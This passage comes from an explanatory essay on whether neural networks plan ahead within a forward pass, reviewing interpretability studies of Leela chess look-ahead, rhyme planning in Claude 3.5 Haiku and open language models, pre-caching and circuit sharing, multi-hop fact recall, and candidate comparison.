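In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of cases, cutting the single weight in head 12 had a larger effect than cutting all the others.

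The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. To test this, they changed the vectors in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the discarded puzzles. But making a network more aggressive should help with any puzzle that calls for a sacrifice, and the changed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The test therefore doesn't show exactly why Leela had failed on the discarded puzzles.

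These results strengthen the case that Leela looks ahead, because look-ahead appears even when the final answer is wrong, but they weaken the case that look-ahead decides the move. Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the correct move and after Leela's move, and it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of the discarded puzzles. If the policy network had internally compared the positions after both moves using that estimate, it would nearly always have chosen the correct move.

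### Does Leela just recognise patterns?

Leela might have learned the example as a single pattern in which a knight can go to g6, a pawn must capture it, and a rook can reach h4. In that case h4 would be part of the pattern, so disrupting h4 would make the knight's move less likely, and a probe could find h4. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

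Removing puzzles that the weak network could solve doesn't rule this out. Leela has 109 million parameters, about 280 times as many as the weak network, so it could know many patterns that the weak network doesn't. Such patterns don't as easily explain why blocking only the consequences of the third move, in the piece-movement heads for the right type of piece, had a large effect, or why Leela reuses head 12 at several depths. Both findings suggest that Leela assembles its answer from parts that work in many different tactics.

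In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the components of a newer version of Leela more closely. They approximated its attention layers and MLPs with components that are easier to interpret, then disabled these one at a time to see which moves they affected. Many components detect something recognisable, such as a square where the queen could give checkmate or the squares a bishop can reach. The components behind different candidate moves mostly form separate, parallel pathways. This supports the idea that Leela scores several moves at once, but the design of the output stage also encourages this separation, because it computes each move's score from the move's start and end squares.

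In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8 per cent and a different capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the mistake to components that overvalued defence. A program that tried each move and checked for mate could not make this mistake. The network seems to add evidence from many detectors, some of which respond to future moves, and the total can favour the wrong move.

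### An experiment that could separate them

One missing experiment is to insert a different future move into the network and see whether the network chooses a first move that prepares for that move. Jenner said that the researchers had no results from this experiment, and that removing the direction found by the probe often harms Leela's play, but random changes can do as much damage. Even if the network did choose such a first move, that might not show that it looks ahead, since inserting one part of a familiar pattern could activate the rest.

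Cruz suggests testing the transformer on boards absent from its training data, or under slightly different rules. New boards alone are a weak test, because they can still contain patterns from that data. Changing the rules could reveal more. For example, if a rook could move at most three squares sideways, it could no longer get from d4 to h4, and the knight sacrifice on g6 would just lose a knight.

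Researchers could briefly train Leela on boards where the new rule affects only the immediate move, then test it on puzzles where the rule first matters on the third move. If Leela computes future moves using what it has learned about how rooks move, it should stop playing the sacrifice without further training. If it has memorised the tactic, it should keep playing the sacrifice, but a network that looks ahead might do the same, because each layer has its own weights and the layers that process future moves might contain a separate copy of the old rule. The test would also need matching puzzles where the sacrifice still works because the rook has only two or three squares to go. A network that had just learned to avoid sacrifices would fail those.

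## Do language models look ahead within a forward pass?

Leela's puzzles have forced solutions, so researchers knew which future move to look for. Rhyming verse similarly narrows down which future word to look for in a language model, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier word. If a model selects that last word early and writes the line to end with it, its internal vectors should encode the word before the line begins, and changing the encoded word should change the line.

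### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case of looking ahead in Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

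To find out what the vectors encode, researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. This network has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Features active at "it" helped activate features for the rhyming sound, which helped activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

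Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases.

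The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", three words earlier in the line, by activating features for comparisons. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" as the planned word led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

It's hard to say how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the second network may have had no feature for the word. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

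### Are two candidates a beam?

Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku considers several alternatives, as a beam search would, but the process they describe differs from Maxwell's idea of a beam search inside the network. A beam search keeps several partial solutions and extends each of them step by step, whereas Haiku's candidates are only the end words of a line it has not yet written. The model then writes that line one token per forward pass.

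There is also no evidence that the model scores each possible end word by how good a line it allows, as a search would. The strength of the "rabbit" feature might reflect such a score, or only how likely the word is after a line about a carrot. Two active features might just mean that the model hasn't settled on one prediction, as when it gives some probability to several next words.

When the researchers added the feature for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". If the model checks its candidates against the rhyme, it must do so before the point where they added the feature, or too weakly to reject a strong candidate.

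The experiments also don't show that the model prunes candidates. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "habit" instead. It may have already had "habit" as a second candidate, or it could have looked up the rhyme again, since the first line was still in the context. A better test would use first lines for which one of two rhymes makes an awkward ending, and follow both candidates through the layers at the line break. If the model prunes, the awkward candidate should appear and then fade, and disabling the component that compares the two should stop it from fading.

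The tracing method could miss such a comparison. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the method traces computation in a replacement model, where the more interpretable network replaces the MLPs. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can trace what a head carries but not why the head attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with a prompt about opposites, where an important step seemed to work by changing where heads attend. If a model used its queries and keys to select a candidate, the method wouldn't show the selection.

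### Other models look back at the rhyme

Most open models seem to handle couplets differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often replacing the vectors in all layers at once made the second line rhyme with the last word from the run the vectors came from.

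| Model | Vectors copied at the last word | Vectors copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Planning isn't needed to explain the high figures for the last word. Replacing all the vectors at "fright" with those at "fear" has much the same effect as changing the word, and a model can look the word up whenever it needs the rhyme. The line break is more informative because its token is the same in both prompts. Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of what it had stored at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and didn't, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

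Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme by probing the vectors at the line break in the largest model of each family, and the signal grew with model size in all three families. In Qwen and Llama, however, replacing those vectors had almost no effect. These models relied on the first line's last word instead, so probes alone would have wrongly suggested that they used the rhyme information at the line break.

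In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 retrieve the rhyme and carry it to the line break. Three of them put at least 95 per cent of their attention on the line's last word. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads copied from that word, 57 per cent of the new lines took the other rhyme, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of lines. The experiment shows that the line break holds the rhyme, but not that it holds particular candidate words, as it did in Haiku.

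A model that looks up the rhyme late could still prepare for it over the last few words. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's vectors for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at the end of a new first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

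Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. If the remaining words set up the rhyme, the model should often choose a rhyming word even without the first line to show that the text is verse. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from models with 1 billion parameters.

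Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more sceptical conclusion for five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made it use a new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But under the same steering, it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words it had originally written, so the new words in between didn't help it reach that rhyme.

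The tracing suggests that, near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound from there. This is content-based retrieval at the point where the rhyme is needed, so the model needs no plan to write the first part of the second line.

The two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme during the comparison, which may have hidden any modest help from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a small hint in those words could raise the score. Their results are also consistent with quite short plans. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets, and these heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in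 larger models that prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night". So there is good evidence that several models prepare the last few words of a line, but the evidence that a model shapes the whole line around its ending is strongest for Haiku.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the choice between "a" and "an" that came up in the discussion of Maxwell's argument. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

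Every model chose "a" correctly in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a", even before a vowel. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. At the word "is", this model had active features for "accountant", and these activated other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun, the models chose "an" less often. When they made those features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong, the models chose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models seem to produce by default.

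"An accountant" might be a single stored phrase, which a model could produce without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models show the same pattern in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on a subtraction and a stored phrase is much less plausible. Smaller models could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Here a later word does affect an earlier one, but this gives little evidence of search, because each prompt has one obvious answer and the model has no alternatives to compare. The result also doesn't show whether a model adds up the probabilities of several possible nouns, as an ideal predictor would, or picks one of them. Prompts in which "pear", "apple" and "orange" are equally likely could help to decide this.

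### Preparing for later words or leaving traces

A vector may contain information about later words even if the model didn't compute that information to help predict them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why such information is present. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will help at a later position. In breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token also happen to be useful later.

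Next-token training can produce pre-caching, in which a model prepares information at one position for use at later ones. Training uses the error at a later position to adjust the computation there and, through attention, at the earlier positions it attends to. This qualifies capybaralet's point that GPT-3's training scores each prediction by itself. But training doesn't reward a model for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the training text already fixes every word.

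Wu and colleagues test between the two explanations with what they call myopic training, which cuts this connection so that each position learns only from its own prediction. If myopic and ordinary models perform equally well, the breadcrumbs explanation is sufficient.

The first experiment used a made-up task that was expected to require preparation. Each position receives a random number x and must output either x or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer network can do this if each position computes sin(10x) for its own number in the first layer and a later position adds up the results in the second. Without preparation, the later position has to compute ten sines at once, which is much harder.

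The ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p, while the myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26. Probes found the sine at each number's own position after the first layer. At p = 0.01, any given sine has only about a 10 per cent chance of being needed, but ordinary training still produced a far better network than myopic training.

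Myopic training made small models like GPT-2 only slightly worse at natural language, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The drop in performance became noticeable in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 2023, so pre-caching seems to increase with model size. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model may also compute it at positions where it has no immediate use. Information about later tokens can therefore appear in a vector as a side effect of what the model learned for other positions.

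In one of their experiments, the network reads random tokens and must then output the tokens that most often followed "A". This takes a circuit like an induction circuit, in which each position records the token before it for later use. Myopic networks couldn't learn the task, so an induction circuit can depend on pre-caching even though it never compares possible futures. In real text, the previous token also helps to predict the next one, which may be why myopic language models do as well as they do.

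Later stages of training may encourage planning more than earlier ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own text face more pressure to plan, because a badly chosen word affects the text they learn from. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on their planning measures. However, neither paper isolates the effect of reinforcement learning or tests the leading models of 2026, which receive much more of it.

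### How far ahead?

How far ahead probes can predict a model's output depends on the kind of text. Ma and Rui trained probes on models' vectors to predict the tokens the models would write several positions later. On general text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better. This suggests that the vectors carry information about distant words mainly where something in the text, such as a rhyme, already constrains those words.

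*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its method compresses a model's internal computation into a short code and measures how much information the code gives about each future token. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, most of the information was about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for later tokens.

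These measures are correlational and can overstate planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the model only has to add 2 each time. These measures can also miss alternative continuations, since the model writes only one. Path-finding tests avoid overstating planning in this way because a model has to work through the steps to succeed. On these tests, Xu and colleagues found limits of five steps for GPT-4o and seven for GPT-5.4.

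### Recalling two facts in a row

A model can also take several steps in one pass when it answers a question from memory. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall two facts that aren't in the prompt, first that the performer is John Lennon (the "bridge entity") and then that his wife was Yoko Ono.

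*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) covers 45,595 prompts of this kind, with 52 combinations of relations. To test the second step, the researchers compared a model's predictions after the indirect prompt with those after a direct prompt that names the bridge entity. Up to 23 per cent of the combinations gave strong evidence of two-step recall, meaning that the recall occurred in more than 80 per cent of cases. The evidence across the whole set was much more mixed.

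Biran and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the order of the layers. The model begins the second step only after it has identified the bridge entity, and the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. Suppose a model stores facts about marriages in layers 10 to 20 but identifies Lennon only in layer 25. It stores both facts but can't combine them, because the computation never returns to earlier layers.

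This limit is stricter than the one on lookups in the text. A head in a late layer can still read from "coffee" in the story about Carla, because the vectors at that position remain available, but a fact stored in an MLP's weights is available only while the computation passes through that layer. If the model writes "John Lennon" as an intermediate step, the problem goes away, because the name then passes through every layer.

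*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same failure differently. It summarises studies in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but the higher layers often didn't use it. The two accounts are compatible, because a layer that lacks the second fact can't use the bridge entity to retrieve it.

When two-step recall succeeds, the intermediate result can control the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut worked alongside the two steps. A correct answer alone therefore can't show which route a model took. Neither route involves choosing between alternatives by comparing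 where they lead.

### Picking the best of several candidates

An early behavioural experiment tested the comparison itself, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI chat models from 2023. Each candidate consisted of an index and a list of digits, and its value was the digit at that index, counting from 0. For example:

- A: 2, [3, 2, 1]
- B: 0, [2, 1, 3]
- C: 1, [2, 3, 1]

The values are 1, 2 and 3, so the right answer is C. The task involves only two of the four parts of a search, scoring and selecting.

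GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did much better when they wrote out the steps than when they had to answer with a single letter. Without written steps, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came before or after the list. GPT-4-turbo had some success when they came before, which let it work out each value while reading that candidate, but it failed when they came after.

When the task appears only at the end of the prompt, the model has to score all the candidates within a few positions. A layer applies its weights once at each position, so scoring three candidates in parallel at one position would take three copies of the same circuit. If each candidate has its own position, one circuit can score them all. Filter heads avoid this problem by matching on properties that earlier layers have already stored, but looking up the digit at a given index is rarely useful before the task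 appears.

The experiment doesn't show that the models failed because they couldn't compare candidates. They also had trouble computing the value of a single candidate when the instructions came last, so they may never have had the right values to compare. A fairer test would use current models and a value they can reliably compute after reading the list, and then increase the number of candidates.
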